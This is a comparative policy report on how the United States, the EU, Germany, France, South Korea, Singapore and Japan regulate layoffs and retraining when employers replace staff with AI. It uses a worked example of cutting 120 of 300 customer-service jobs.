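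In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips told employers to pay more attention to the draft's provisions on layoffs, workers who raise concerns about AI, and federal monitoring of the labour market. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, also favoured more transparency when AI is a substantial factor in a large layoff.

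Ordinary layoff-notice rules would probably survive such a law because they apply to every large layoff, whether or not AI is involved, and the WARN Act expressly preserves workers' rights under other laws. SB 951 is more vulnerable because its additional duties depend on the use of AI. A court would have to decide whether it regulates AI or layoffs, and the answer would depend on how Congress words the override. SB 947 would be easier to challenge, since it directly restricts how employers use AI. If Congress included its own disclosure rule, employers in all 50 states would have to report, but California might lose its more detailed rule.

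### Moving 120 of 300 jobs to AI agents

Suppose the customer-service centre is in the United States, all 300 employees work full-time at one site, and the company dismisses 120 of them at once. The cut covers 40 per cent of the staff and more than 50 people, so it exceeds both thresholds in the federal test. If the company gives notice on 1 March 2027, the jobs can end on 30 April. The company does not have to justify the decision, negotiate, offer other work or pay severance. A Chinese employer making the same lawful cut would owe the dismissed workers a total of 600 months' pay.

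If the company gives no notice, it owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay. Most courts count only the working days in that period, about 43. At $20 an hour, or $800 a week, that comes to $6,880 a person and roughly $826,000 for all 120 workers, plus benefits. The company would save $96,000 a week in wages, so it would recover the back pay in about nine weeks, leaving aside legal fees and the cost of the AI system. Some employers pay people for the notice period and send them home at once.

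The company could also avoid the duty by splitting the dismissals. If it dismisses 98 people at the end of March and 22 in July, the first group is just under 33 per cent of the staff and the second falls outside the 90-day window. This would not work if the 98 make up a distinct operating unit, such as the whole telephone team. A court may also have to decide whether people who answer calls from home belong to the site that assigns their work.

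New York requires 90 days' notice, so the jobs could not end before 30 May. The company would have to answer the question about automation, and state officials could enforce the rules without waiting for workers to sue. But New York uses a one-third test for a cut of this size, so the company could avoid the notice requirement by dismissing 98 people first. California has no such test, and a cut of 98 would require notice there because it exceeds 50. From January, the company would also have to describe the AI agents and the work they are taking over.

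New Jersey comes closest to the Chinese rule on pay. It requires 90 days' notice and a week's severance for each full year of service, so the 120 workers would receive five weeks' pay on average, or about $4,000 each.

After the jobs end, a New York worker on this wage could draw about $400 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, or $10,400. The same worker in Florida might receive $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. In China, a worker with the same length of service could draw benefits for up to 18 months.

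None of these notice rules applies if the centre shrinks by not filling vacancies. Hawley and Warner's bill would count those vacancies as jobs left unfilled because of AI, but only if the company is listed on a stock exchange or the Labor Department decides to include private companies of its size.

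## The European Union: information, consultation and negotiated compensation

EU law requires employers in all 27 member states to inform and consult workers' representatives before large job cuts. Each state decides which reasons justify a dismissal, how much severance an employer owes and how long unemployment benefit lasts, so the same job cuts can cost far more in one country than in another.

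### The case for bargaining over AI

Supporters of this approach want workers to have a say while the company can still change its plans, for example on whether AI agents take only the simple calls or replace the whole department. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, called for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of workplace technology. They argued that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

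Kirton-Darling (2026) added, in *Europe's Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act*, that employers still restructure without involving workers, and that this causes a political backlash. The article is mainly about steel, chemicals and other energy-intensive industries, but introducing an AI system without warning could cause the same resentment.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding law rather than guidance. Its demands include workforce planning through collective bargaining, a right to training, and help in moving to other posts. Supporters also want public money to pay for part of the transition, because the whole economy gains from higher productivity while a small group of workers bears most of the loss.

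In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape (2026) reports that the employers' federation BusinessEurope warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. BusinessEurope considers job quality in Europe generally good and worries more about an ageing, shrinking workforce and skills shortages. As in China, a shortage of workers raises the economic cost of delaying AI.

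The unions' allies reply that consultation need not reduce the gains from AI. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are a small sample, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already get on well with their staff. The experiment also does not show how long consultation takes when a firm plans to dismiss people and the two sides have much less in common.

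Existing rules have not kept AI out of European companies. In an EU survey published in October 2026, which Aloisi and De Stefano also cite, 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or assesses work). But the survey cannot show how many would use them under lighter rules.

### Consultation before collective redundancies

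The Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 (98/59/EC) sets out when an employer must consult. Member states choose between a 30-day test that depends on the size of the workplace and a 90-day test that applies regardless of size.

| Period | Employees at the workplace | Dismissals that trigger the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 to 99 | At least 10 |
| 30 days | 100 to 299 | At least 10 per cent |
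| 30 days | 300 or more | At least 30 |
| 90 days | Any number | At least 20 |

These are minimum standards, and a state may set lower thresholds. They catch much smaller cuts than the American federal test.

The employer must begin consulting "in good time". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the duty starts when a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate or plan redundancies. A company whose board decides to move customer service to AI agents therefore cannot wait until the agents are working to begin consulting. The employer must tell the workers' representatives in writing why it wants the cuts, how many people it would dismiss, over what period and how it would select them. The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to soften their effects, for example through retraining.

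The employer must also notify a public authority, usually the employment service. The dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days later, and states may let the authority extend this to 60 days. The authority is supposed to use this time to look for solutions. In 2005 the court ruled that an employer may not give workers notice of dismissal until it has finished consulting and notified the authority.

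Both sides must aim for an agreement but do not have to reach one. The directive does not give workers a veto, set minimum severance or require the authority's approval. An employer that has consulted properly can carry out its original plan.

An employer that demotes people may face the same rules. In a Spanish case in 2015, a worker ended her contract after her employer cut her fixed pay by 25 per cent for economic reasons, and the court counted this as a redundancy. Splitting job cuts into batches is also harder than in the United States, because the court ruled in 2020 that member states must look at any consecutive 30 or 90 days that include the disputed dismissal. Employers can still avoid the rules by spacing batches further apart or letting fixed-term contracts run out.

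### Information before anyone loses a job

A second directive (2002/14/EC) covers the period before an employer plans any dismissals. Each state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform workers' representatives about the business and its finances. They must also inform and consult the representatives about how employment is likely to develop, especially when jobs are under threat. They must consult with the aim of reaching an agreement on decisions likely to change work organisation or contracts substantially.

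The directive does not mention AI, but a plan to give most customer calls to AI agents would probably count as a substantial change in work organisation. A planned hiring freeze affects the likely development of employment, so employers should tell representatives about that too. Dismissal rules do not cover hiring freezes. The directive helps job seekers only indirectly, though, because the representatives speak for existing staff, who may accept a freeze because it spares their own jobs.

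The directive requires that representatives get the information early enough to study it and prepare for the talks, but it doesn't set a number of days. Each member state sets its own penalties, so a company can treat consultation as a formality in a country with weak enforcement, particularly if its employees have never chosen any representatives.

### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also requires employers to give notice before using a high-risk AI system at work. Under Article 26(7), they must tell the affected workers and workers' representatives that the workers will be subject to the system. Pape notes that the act requires little else of employers apart from ensuring human oversight.

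"High-risk" does not refer to the risk of job losses. In employment, the act classifies AI as high-risk mainly when it helps an employer to manage people, for instance by:

- placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications or assessing candidates;
- deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal;
- assigning tasks according to a person's behaviour or character;
- monitoring and evaluating performance or behaviour.

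An AI agent that rebooks a customer's flight does none of these things. A company could replace 120 employees with such agents without having to inform anyone under Article 26(7). But if the company used AI to score its staff and choose which 120 to dismiss, the scoring system would be high-risk.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers AI used in employment as well as in fields such as education and credit assessment.

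The amended act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with stricter rules for public authorities. A private employer that starts scoring its staff in November 2027 might therefore never have to give them this notice. Data protection law would still require it to explain how it uses their personal data.

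The same amendment weakened the act's training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Neither version requires employers to train workers replaced by AI.

### The Quality Jobs Act and Parliament's requests

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act to extend workers' rights. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five subjects: AI and algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In total, 12 trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations responded to the first round of consultation. The second round ended on 28 September 2026.

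In August, the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, and by early December it had still not published its proposal. The building workers' federation EFBWW reported that 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December, though they were demanding limits on subcontracting rather than rules on AI. Unions then asked the Commission to rework the act, and Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the expected publication date.

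Publication would only begin the legislative process. Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text, and states usually get about two years to write a directive into national law. New duties are therefore unlikely to bind employers before 2029.

The European Parliament has requested two laws relevant to AI at work. It cannot formally propose legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a resolution of 17 December 2025, requested a directive on these subjects. According to Pape's summary, the directive should guarantee transparency, human oversight, data protection, and information and consultation. ETUC welcomed the vote in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, citing reports of automated dismissals, intrusive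 surveillance and more intense work.

Those complaints are mostly about management by software, which Aloisi and De Stefano regard as the more immediate problem for millions of workers. They want employers to assess a system's risks before introducing it and to suspend it if it does harm. The risks they list include discrimination and damage to health, but not job losses. China's employment-risk assessment covers jobs but not how the system treats the workers who remain.

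Parliament's other request, made in January 2026, would do more for workers at risk of displacement. It was for a directive on just transitions, with an individual right to training during working hours and support for businesses and local job creation. According to Pape, the Commission's own work on fair transitions could also strengthen workers' early involvement in company decisions. Employers could still replace staff under both ideas, but workers would get help before they lose their jobs.

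### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund is a small EU fund for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings. The EU created it in 2006 for people displaced by changes in world trade. Since 2021 it has covered major restructuring from any cause, including automation.

A government can normally apply when at least 200 people lose their jobs within four months at one company and the suppliers and other firms that depend on it. Smaller companies in the same region and industry can also reach the threshold together. The fund pays at least 60 per cent of the cost of training, career advice, job-search help and start-up grants, and the member state pays the rest. The fund does not replace unemployment benefit or anything the employer owes by law. The customer-service centre's 120 dismissals would not qualify unless enough related firms also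 cut jobs or the government could show exceptional circumstances.

In April 2025 the Commission proposed opening the fund to workers facing imminent dismissal in a restructuring. They could then start retraining before losing their jobs, as in China's unemployment buffer period, but with public money.

In 2024 EU governments cut the fund's annual ceiling from 186 million to 30 million euros, in 2018 prices. At 5,000 euros a person, 30 million would support about 6,000 people a year in a union of some 450 million, so national programmes have to provide most of the support.

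### What German works councils can do about AI

Germany goes well beyond the EU minimum through works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Councils are optional, and any workplace with at least five permanent employees is eligible to have one. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, and although these are mostly the larger ones, well under half of private-sector employees work in them.

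The Works Constitution Act gives a council different powers over different parts of an AI project.

| What the employer wants to do | The council's right | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI into work processes | Early information and discussion | The employer |
| Use technology that can monitor staff | Consent | A conciliation committee |
| Change tasks so that staff lack the necessary skills | A joint decision on training | A conciliation committee |
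| Make a major change that could seriously harm staff | Negotiation over whether, when and how | The employer, after a genuine attempt to agree |
| Leave staff worse off through such a change | A social plan | A conciliation committee |
| Dismiss a particular employee | A hearing beforehand | The employer, though the employee can sue |

The conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who can break a tie. The employer pays for it. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one.

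A 2021 reform requires employers to discuss the use of AI in work processes with the council while they are still planning it. The reform also made it easier for the council to hire an expert at the employer's expense, because the council no longer has to show that it needs one to assess AI. This addresses a practical weakness of consultation, which is that representatives can hardly suggest another way of using a system they do not understand.

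The council's strongest power over technology concerns monitoring. Courts apply it to any system capable of recording what employees do, even if the employer does not intend to monitor them. At the customer-service centre, the AI agents would probably pass difficult calls to the remaining staff and log how each person handled them. In that case, the company would need the council's consent, or a committee decision, before it switched the agents on. Like the AI Act, German law is stricter about software that monitors workers than about software that replaces them, but a council can use its power over monitoring to gain time and concessions on the replacement of staff.

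The monitoring power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, and the employer could not see what they did there. An AI agent that the company runs and connects to its own telephone system is much more likely to need the works council's consent.

The joint decision on training may help displaced workers more directly. If a change in tasks leaves employees without the skills they need, the council can demand training and ask the committee to impose it. Since April 2024, the public employment agency has also been able to pay 60 per cent of the net wages that workers lose while they train for a different job with the same employer, or 67 per cent if they have children. The payments are available only if structural change creates a need for training among at least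 20 per cent of the staff, or 10 per cent in companies with fewer than 250 employees. The employer pays for the course and needs an agreement with its works council or a union. The scheme helps only if the company has other work to offer.

### The balancing of interests and the social plan

When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, it must negotiate two documents with the council. The balancing of interests (*Interessenausgleich*) covers whether, when and how the change will happen. The two sides might agree to move 80 jobs to AI instead of 120, or to spread the cuts over two years. The committee can mediate but cannot impose terms on these points, so the employer has the final say on them.

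An employer that does not seriously try to reach this agreement, or departs from it without a compelling reason, owes the affected workers compensation. A court can award a dismissed worker up to 12 months' pay, and more for some older employees with long service. Regional labour courts disagree about whether a council can obtain an order stopping dismissals until the talks end.

The social plan covers the financial consequences, and here the committee can impose a settlement. If the change consists only of dismissals, the council can insist on a plan once the cut is large enough, for example 15 per cent of the staff or 60 people in a workplace with 250 to 499 employees. New companies are exempt for their first four years. The committee must weigh the workers' losses against what the company can afford, and should consider their chances of finding other work.

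German law sets no formula for payments under a social plan. Negotiators often multiply monthly pay by years of service and by a factor. Half a month's pay for each year is a common starting point, and profitable companies with strong unions may pay several times as much. The plan can pay more to parents or people with disabilities and less to workers who refuse a suitable job.

A social plan can also provide for a transfer company, a temporary employer that takes on the displaced workers while they train and look for jobs. The employment agency pays them 60 or 67 per cent of their lost net wages for up to 12 months. The former employer covers other costs, such as social insurance contributions, and may top up their pay. This arrangement resembles China's buffer period, except that it has a maximum length and a source of funding.

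Individual dismissal law applies as well. In workplaces with more than ten employees, anyone with over six months' service can challenge a dismissal. The employer must show that the job no longer exists and that it has no suitable vacancy, including one the worker could fill after reasonable retraining. When choosing between people in similar jobs, the employer must consider age, length of service, dependants and severe disability.

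German judges check that a company really made and carried out the decision to automate, and reject the decision only if it was plainly irrational or arbitrary. They do not normally ask whether the company needed to automate. In Liu's case, the Beijing arbitrators counted the choice to adopt AI against the employer. A German company may adopt AI, but if it has a works council, it must negotiate over the consequences.

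### State approval in France

France relies more on officials than Germany does. A company with at least 50 employees that plans to dismiss ten or more within 30 days must draw up a job-protection plan, with measures for redeployment and training. The labour authority must approve the plan before the company can dismiss anyone. It has 15 days to decide if unions representing a majority have signed the plan, and 21 if the employer wrote it alone. Before that review, the elected staff committee has up to three months to give its opinion on a cut of 120 people. French law expressly allows dismissal because of technological change, but the employer must first try to find the worker another post.

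French courts can also halt an AI project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its staff committee. The company had called the rollout a pilot, but employees were already using the tools. The ruling supports the employers' complaint that consultation causes delay, although much of the delay in this case came from the company's decision to start before consultation ended.

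### Replacing 120 of 300 jobs in Germany

Suppose the customer-service centre is in Germany and has a works council, and each of the 120 people has five years' service and earns 3,000 euros a month. The cut is 40 per cent of the staff, so the company has to negotiate, and the council can insist on a social plan.

The company presents its plan on 1 March 2027, and the two sides agree three months later, on 31 May. In June the company notifies the employment agency and then gives the workers notice. For workers with five years' service, the statutory notice period is two months and must end on the last day of a calendar month, so their jobs end on 31 August. The one-month wait after notifying the agency runs during the notice period. The three months of talks are an assumption, since talks have no fixed length, and a dispute before the conciliation committee could add several more months.

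| | China | United States (federal law) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | About new contracts, finished in February | None required | With the works council, March to May |
| Jobs can end | 31 March | 30 April | 31 August |
| Pay for five years' service | 5 months | None | 2.5 months at half a month per year; 5 months at a full month |

At half a month's pay per year, each worker receives 7,500 euros and the company pays 900,000 euros in total. It saves 360,000 euros in wages each month, so it recovers the compensation in two and a half months, leaving aside the cost of the AI system and the negotiations.

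The delay may cost more than the compensation. If the AI agents could take over on 1 April, five extra months of wages come to 1.8 million euros, twice the cost of the social plan. The employers' objection is strongest on this point. The cost of delay also explains why a company may offer more money for a quick agreement, and why a council has little reason to hurry. The workers get five more months of normal pay while they look for another job.

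If the company skipped the talks and dismissed everyone in March, the compensation could reach 1,440 months' pay, or 4.3 million euros, although courts often award less. German courts have also long treated mass dismissals as void when the employer failed to consult the works council or notify the agency first. The company might then have to keep paying people it thought it had dismissed.

A worker under 50 could spend up to a year in a transfer company and then draw unemployment benefit for up to another year, at 60 or 67 per cent of previous net pay. A worker who instead signs a termination agreement without a good reason can lose the first 12 weeks of benefit.

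If the centre has no works council, the company does not have to negotiate a social plan, though it must still notify the agency, give notice and show that the jobs have gone. Employees who elect a council only after the company has begun the cuts cannot demand a plan. Germany has no general right to severance pay, so a worker there could receive less than a Chinese worker dismissed lawfully after the same length of service.

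The company could also let 30 people leave each year and not replace them. If it had a council, it would have to disclose this in its staffing plans and might still have to negotiate, because German law counts fundamentally new working methods as a major change even without dismissals. The council could ask for training or a slower rollout for the people who remain, but it could not make the company fill the vacancies.

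## South Korea, Singapore, Japan, Britain and India

Since 2010, South Korea has assessed how government policies affect jobs, and its system is the closest precedent for China's employment-risk assessment. Singapore lets employers cut jobs fairly freely but requires them to notify the labour ministry when they do, and it spends heavily on retraining. Japan subsidises training amid a labour shortage. Britain makes employers consult before large job cuts. India has official plans for AI jobs, but most of its workers do informal work, without a written contract or social insurance, and employment law hardly covers them.

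| Country | Main tool | When it acts | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Employment impact assessment | In theory before a policy starts; usually during or after it | No, only public bodies |
| Singapore | Notice of job cuts to the ministry, followed by job-search help and training | Just after workers learn of the cut | The notice does, for employers with at least 10 staff |
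| Japan | Training subsidies | Mostly while people still have their jobs | No |
| Britain | Redundancy consultation | At least 30 or 45 days before the first dismissal | Yes, for cuts of 20 or more |
| India | Plans for AI skills and jobs | Before displacement | No, though labour law binds formal employers |

### South Korea's employment impact assessment

Under the Framework Act on Employment Policy, South Korean ministries and local governments must try to assess how their policies affect jobs and take the results into account. The labour minister can also have a policy assessed if it is likely to affect employment strongly, either at another ministry's request or on the minister's own initiative. An advisory council that includes employers' and workers' representatives can also select a policy for assessment. Parliament created the legal basis in 2009, and the first six assessments followed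 in 2010, on subjects such as regional industries and foreign investment, according to a 2011 article from the Korea Labor Institute, a state research body.

A team of at least three researchers studies each topic for more than six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment "Selected 8 Tasks for Employment Impact Assessment"* (2024). The labour ministry sends the findings to the ministries concerned and monitors their response. By law it must publish the results. The minister can recommend changes to a policy but cannot stop it. If the minister recommends a change, the public body responsible must draw up an improvement plan and report back, unless special circumstances prevent it.

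The council chose 11 topics for 2026, five of them in promising industries such as AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangyang Designated as Preemptive Employment Crisis Response Area* (2026). They include subsidies for smart factories and a programme to train AI specialists. The smart-factory study most resembles the Chinese idea, since the state is paying for automation that may eliminate jobs. But it covers the whole subsidy programme, whereas China's officials are supposed to look at individual AI projects.

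In *창업기업의 성장단계별 지원 정책의 고용영향*, Lee Kyung-hee (2026) assessed start-up grants by linking four sets of company and insurance records and comparing companies that received grants with similar ones that did not. Grants for people who had not yet registered a business added an average of 0.34 jobs per company, while grants for companies three to seven years old added 2.71, or about 24 per cent of their staff. The researchers also surveyed 726 start-ups and interviewed founders. They recommended more money for wages and a reward for companies that keep their new employees after the grant ends.

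This method relies on data about what happened to the companies, so researchers can only use it afterwards. The grants dated from 2019 to 2022, and the summary came out in May 2026. The comparison also misses jobs lost at rivals. If a subsidised company takes customers from an unsubsidised one in the comparison group, the rival's losses make the grant look more effective. This would be a serious flaw in a study of AI, because a company that automates may grow while its competitors lay people off.

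Most Korean assessments come too late to change the original decision. About 80 per cent of those in the last five years took place while the policy was running or after it had ended, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 고용영향평가 사전평가 10% 그쳐…메가프로젝트 인력예측 놓친다*, a report based on a study for the labour ministry. Advance assessments fell from 26.5 per cent of the total in 2013–2019 to 10.3 per cent in 2020–2024, according to an editorial in the Electronic Times, which published the report. The newspaper complained that the government was failing to predict how many workers its large chip and AI projects would need. It was worried about a shortage of skilled people, so such assessments can serve industrial policy as well as protect jobs.

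Ministries can use a late assessment to improve the next round of a subsidy, but it does little for someone whose job disappeared in the first round. South Korean officials still seldom assess a policy in advance, despite a legal duty to assess policies, a research institute and 16 years of practice. China has tied its assessment to the review of a project, which should help with timing, but its officials will have to rely on forecasts rather than the kind of data Lee Kyung-hee used.

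### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robots

South Korea's best-known dispute over AI and jobs concerns robots that are not yet in its factories. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor presented Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a trade show in Las Vegas. The company plans to use the robots at its plants abroad, including one in the US state of Georgia. Hyundai's Korean union expected the robots to come to Korea later and wanted guarantees before they arrived.

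In June, 92 per cent of Hyundai workers backed a strike, and the union demanded a veto over the robots, according to Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*. The strikes, which were also over pay, began in July and lasted 60 hours in total, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put lost production at about 55,200 vehicles and lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (about 1.7 billion dollars). But Lee Min-hyung (2026), in the same newspaper's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, put lost sales at more than 1 trillion won.

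Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal on 25 August, subject to a vote by union members. Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technology and to add 500 technical workers on its Korean production lines over two years. The reported terms do not give the union a veto. The union has roughly 40,000 members, so 500 posts are a modest gain, and the company could still leave other posts empty as people retire. However, the union won these promises before any robot had replaced a Korean worker, and few employees elsewhere get to bargain that early.

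Hyundai and the union are also discussing fixed monthly salaries for production workers (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). These workers now earn much of their income from overtime and night shifts. If robots took over those shifts, the workers would keep their jobs but take home much less. Fixed salaries would protect them from this loss, which dismissal law does not cover. Experts quoted in the article warned that stable pay should not reduce productivity.

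An amended trade union law has made such disputes easier to pursue since March 2026 by also allowing unions to strike over management decisions that affect working conditions. Courts have not settled how far this applies to a decision to buy robots. Most Korean workers would gain little from the change in any case, because only about one in eight belongs to a union and few unions can stop production as Hyundai's can.

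### The Korean government's answer

President Lee Jae-myung responded to the Hyundai union in January by saying the country could not avoid the new technology and would have to adapt. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former train driver and union leader, has put more emphasis on sharing the gains. Kim said in July that society as a whole, including suppliers and local communities, had produced the profits from AI, and called for a new social contract, iNews24 reported.

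On 9 July South Korea's government announced its first plan under a law on job security during industrial change. It aims to train one million people in AI and add 600 billion won to an investment fund meant to share the gains from growth, according to NewsTomato's *AI발 일자리 충격에…성과공유형 성장펀드 '6000억 추가' 조성* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 196,000 people took AI courses for work, three times as many as a year earlier, Kim told parliament in August, as NewsTomato reported. At that pace the government would reach one million in about two and a half years. The attendance figure does not show how many participants found or kept a job as a result.

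The plan also tries to prevent late assessments by having officials assess at-risk industries, looking one year and five years ahead, according to fnnews' *'AI Shock' Job Dashboard to Be Launched* (2026). A public dashboard, modelled on one at Stanford University, will track AI's effect on jobs by industry. The ministry hopes to launch it in the second half of 2027, and by 2028 at the latest.

If the dashboard shows heavy losses, the government can already designate an area as at risk of an employment crisis, which gives local employers and workers easier access to wage subsidies, training and loans. In February 2026 it did so for the steel city of Gwangyang, where the number of insured workers in steel and related industries had fallen for more than three months in a row. China's guidelines contain no comparable trigger for action. But the Korean designation applies to a region, and AI may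 cut a few office jobs in every city without causing a visible crisis in any of them.

The government has so far offered only talks on lost income. The labour ministry said it was difficult to find a short-term way of making up for lost wages, and it opened a dialogue with employers and unions, according to fnnews' *Discussion on Ways to Offset Wages Cut by AI* (2026). 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서⋯노동자는 뺐다*, reported in October that a government agency is surveying executives and personnel managers at 500 companies, but no workers, about how AI affects society and jobs. Only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialises in employment. After members of parliament objected, the agency promised to involve labour groups.

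Korean employers think the country already protects jobs too much. Kim Chang-beom, vice-chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, said in July that companies tied to the rigid labour market of the industrial era would struggle to lead in AI, according to the Electronic Times. The next day Bang Hyung-jun, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, gave different reasons for adopting AI. Bang argued that South Korea depends on exports, so its companies need AI to compete, and that its working-age population is shrinking so fast that replacing labour is not necessarily a bad thing. Cai Fang makes a similar point about China, but in both countries displaced workers may not be able to fill the vacancies left by a shrinking workforce.

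### Replacing 120 of 300 jobs in South Korea

The employment impact assessment would not cover the customer-service centre, because a private company's purchase of AI agents is not a public policy. Other laws would still apply to the centre. Any workplace with at least 30 employees must have a joint council of managers and staff, and the company must discuss new technology with the council but does not need its agreement.

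To dismiss 120 people, the company must show an urgent business need, try to avoid the dismissals, choose fairly and consult the union or the workers' representative. Courts have accepted cuts made to prevent a future crisis as well as those made in response to a present one. A profitable company that only wants to save wages would have a weaker case. Workers who successfully challenge their dismissal can get their jobs back with the pay they missed.

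The company must start consulting at least 50 days before the dismissals. If it starts on 1 March 2027, the jobs can end on 20 April at the earliest. It must report the plan to the labour ministry by 21 March and give each worker 30 days' notice or a month's pay. If it sends the notices only after the 50 days, the jobs end on 20 May. That is later than in China or under American federal law, but earlier than in the German example.

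A Korean worker with five years' service receives about five months' severance pay, as in China. Employers owe this money even to people who resign, so a company saves no severance by freezing hiring and letting staff leave. But it avoids having to prove an urgent need for layoffs, so a company with high staff turnover still has a good reason to wait.

After that, a dismissed worker under 50 with five years of insurance can draw unemployment benefit for 210 days. Someone who earned 3 million won a month would get the minimum rate for full-time workers, about 66,000 won a day in 2026, or almost 14 million won in total. Workers who resign are normally not eligible for the benefit.

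### Singapore: notice to the ministry and money for retraining

Singapore's leaders say they protect workers rather than jobs. The country is small and depends on foreign investment, and they fear companies would go elsewhere if unable to change their workforce quickly. Employers do not need official approval to dismiss people whose jobs they no longer need (known in Singapore as retrenchment). The state then tries to get those people into new work fast.

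Since November 2021, employers in Singapore with at least ten employees have had to notify the Ministry of Manpower whenever they retrench anyone. Previously, they had to report only cuts of five or more workers within six months. Employers must report within five working days of telling the worker, and the ministry can fine those that don't. The rule covers the small rounds of layoffs that American companies can use to avoid giving notice. It is meant to let the ministry and its partners contact workers with offers of job matching and training, but it gives workers no extra warning because they have already been told.

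Workers' notice periods are set by their contracts. If the contract doesn't specify one, someone with five years' service must get four weeks' notice. Severance is not compulsory. Guidelines agreed by the government, employers and unions recommend between two weeks' and one month's pay per year of service for workers with at least two years' service. The ministry has found that about nine in ten companies that retrench staff pay some severance. A five-year worker at the customer-service centre could therefore expect between two and a half and five months' pay, but could not sue for it unless a contract provided for it.

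After decades without an unemployment benefit, Singapore introduced SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support in April 2025. It pays up to 6,000 Singapore dollars (about 4,600 US dollars) over six months, starting at 1,500 dollars a month and falling to 750 for the last three months. Recipients must have lost their job involuntarily and have earned no more than 5,000 dollars a month on average. To receive each payment, they must apply for jobs, see a career coach or take courses. The government expected to help up to 60,000 people a year, more than 60 per cent of residents who lose work involuntarily. The income limit excludes many of the programmers and analysts whose work AI can do. The scheme also excludes foreigners on work permits, who make up a large part of the workforce.

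Singapore spends more generously on mid-career training. In May 2024 every citizen aged 40 or over received 4,000 dollars of credit for selected courses. Those who study full-time can also get half their previous income, up to 3,000 dollars a month, for up to 24 months. This support is much more useful to a displaced clerk than a short AI course, because two years is long enough to learn a new occupation. About 555,000 people took state-supported training in 2024, up from 520,000 the year before, but most were taking short courses rather than changing careers.

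Unions have a role in Singapore's system that they lack in most of Asia. The National Trades Union Congress, which is close to the governing party, sets up training committees with individual companies. A public grant covers up to 70 per cent of the cost of a company's project to introduce new technology if the project also improves workers' pay or career prospects. The company receives the money before anyone loses a job. In 2025 the government added about 200 million dollars to the grant. China's guidelines encourage companies to plan for their workers in the same way but provide no funding for it.

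This kind of cooperation works as long as companies value it. In January 2024 Lazada, an online retailer owned by the Chinese group Alibaba, dismissed staff without first consulting their union. The union protested publicly, the ministry expressed concern, and Lazada agreed to give those affected extra help. Public embarrassment was enough to influence Lazada, but it might not be enough to influence a company that is closing its Singapore office anyway.

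In its February 2026 budget, Singapore's government went further in linking jobs and skills by announcing a merger of its training and employment agencies. It also announced tax relief for companies that invest in AI and free use of paid AI tools for citizens who complete certain courses. The tax relief does not depend on what happens to a company's employees, so the budget speeds up displacement while also paying for its effects. The government accepts this because it regards slow adoption as the greater danger.

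### Japan: training people who still have jobs

Japan has too few workers. Unemployment is below 3 per cent, and the population has been shrinking for more than 15 years. The economy ministry projected in January 2026 that by 2040 the country could have a surplus of about 4.4 million office workers and a shortage of 3.4 million people who can work with AI and robots. If the projection is roughly right, Japan's main task is to move people between occupations, and it makes sense to start before they lose their jobs.

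Most of the money therefore goes to people in work. When a company retrains staff for a new line of business or for digital work, the state can pay 75 per cent of the course fees for a small company and 60 per cent for a large one, plus up to 1,000 yen (about 6 dollars) an hour towards wages during the training. Employees who choose their own course can recover up to 80 per cent of the fee for the most demanding programmes. Since October 2025, people with at least five years of insurance who take unpaid leave to study have been able to draw the equivalent of unemployment benefit for 90 to 150 days.

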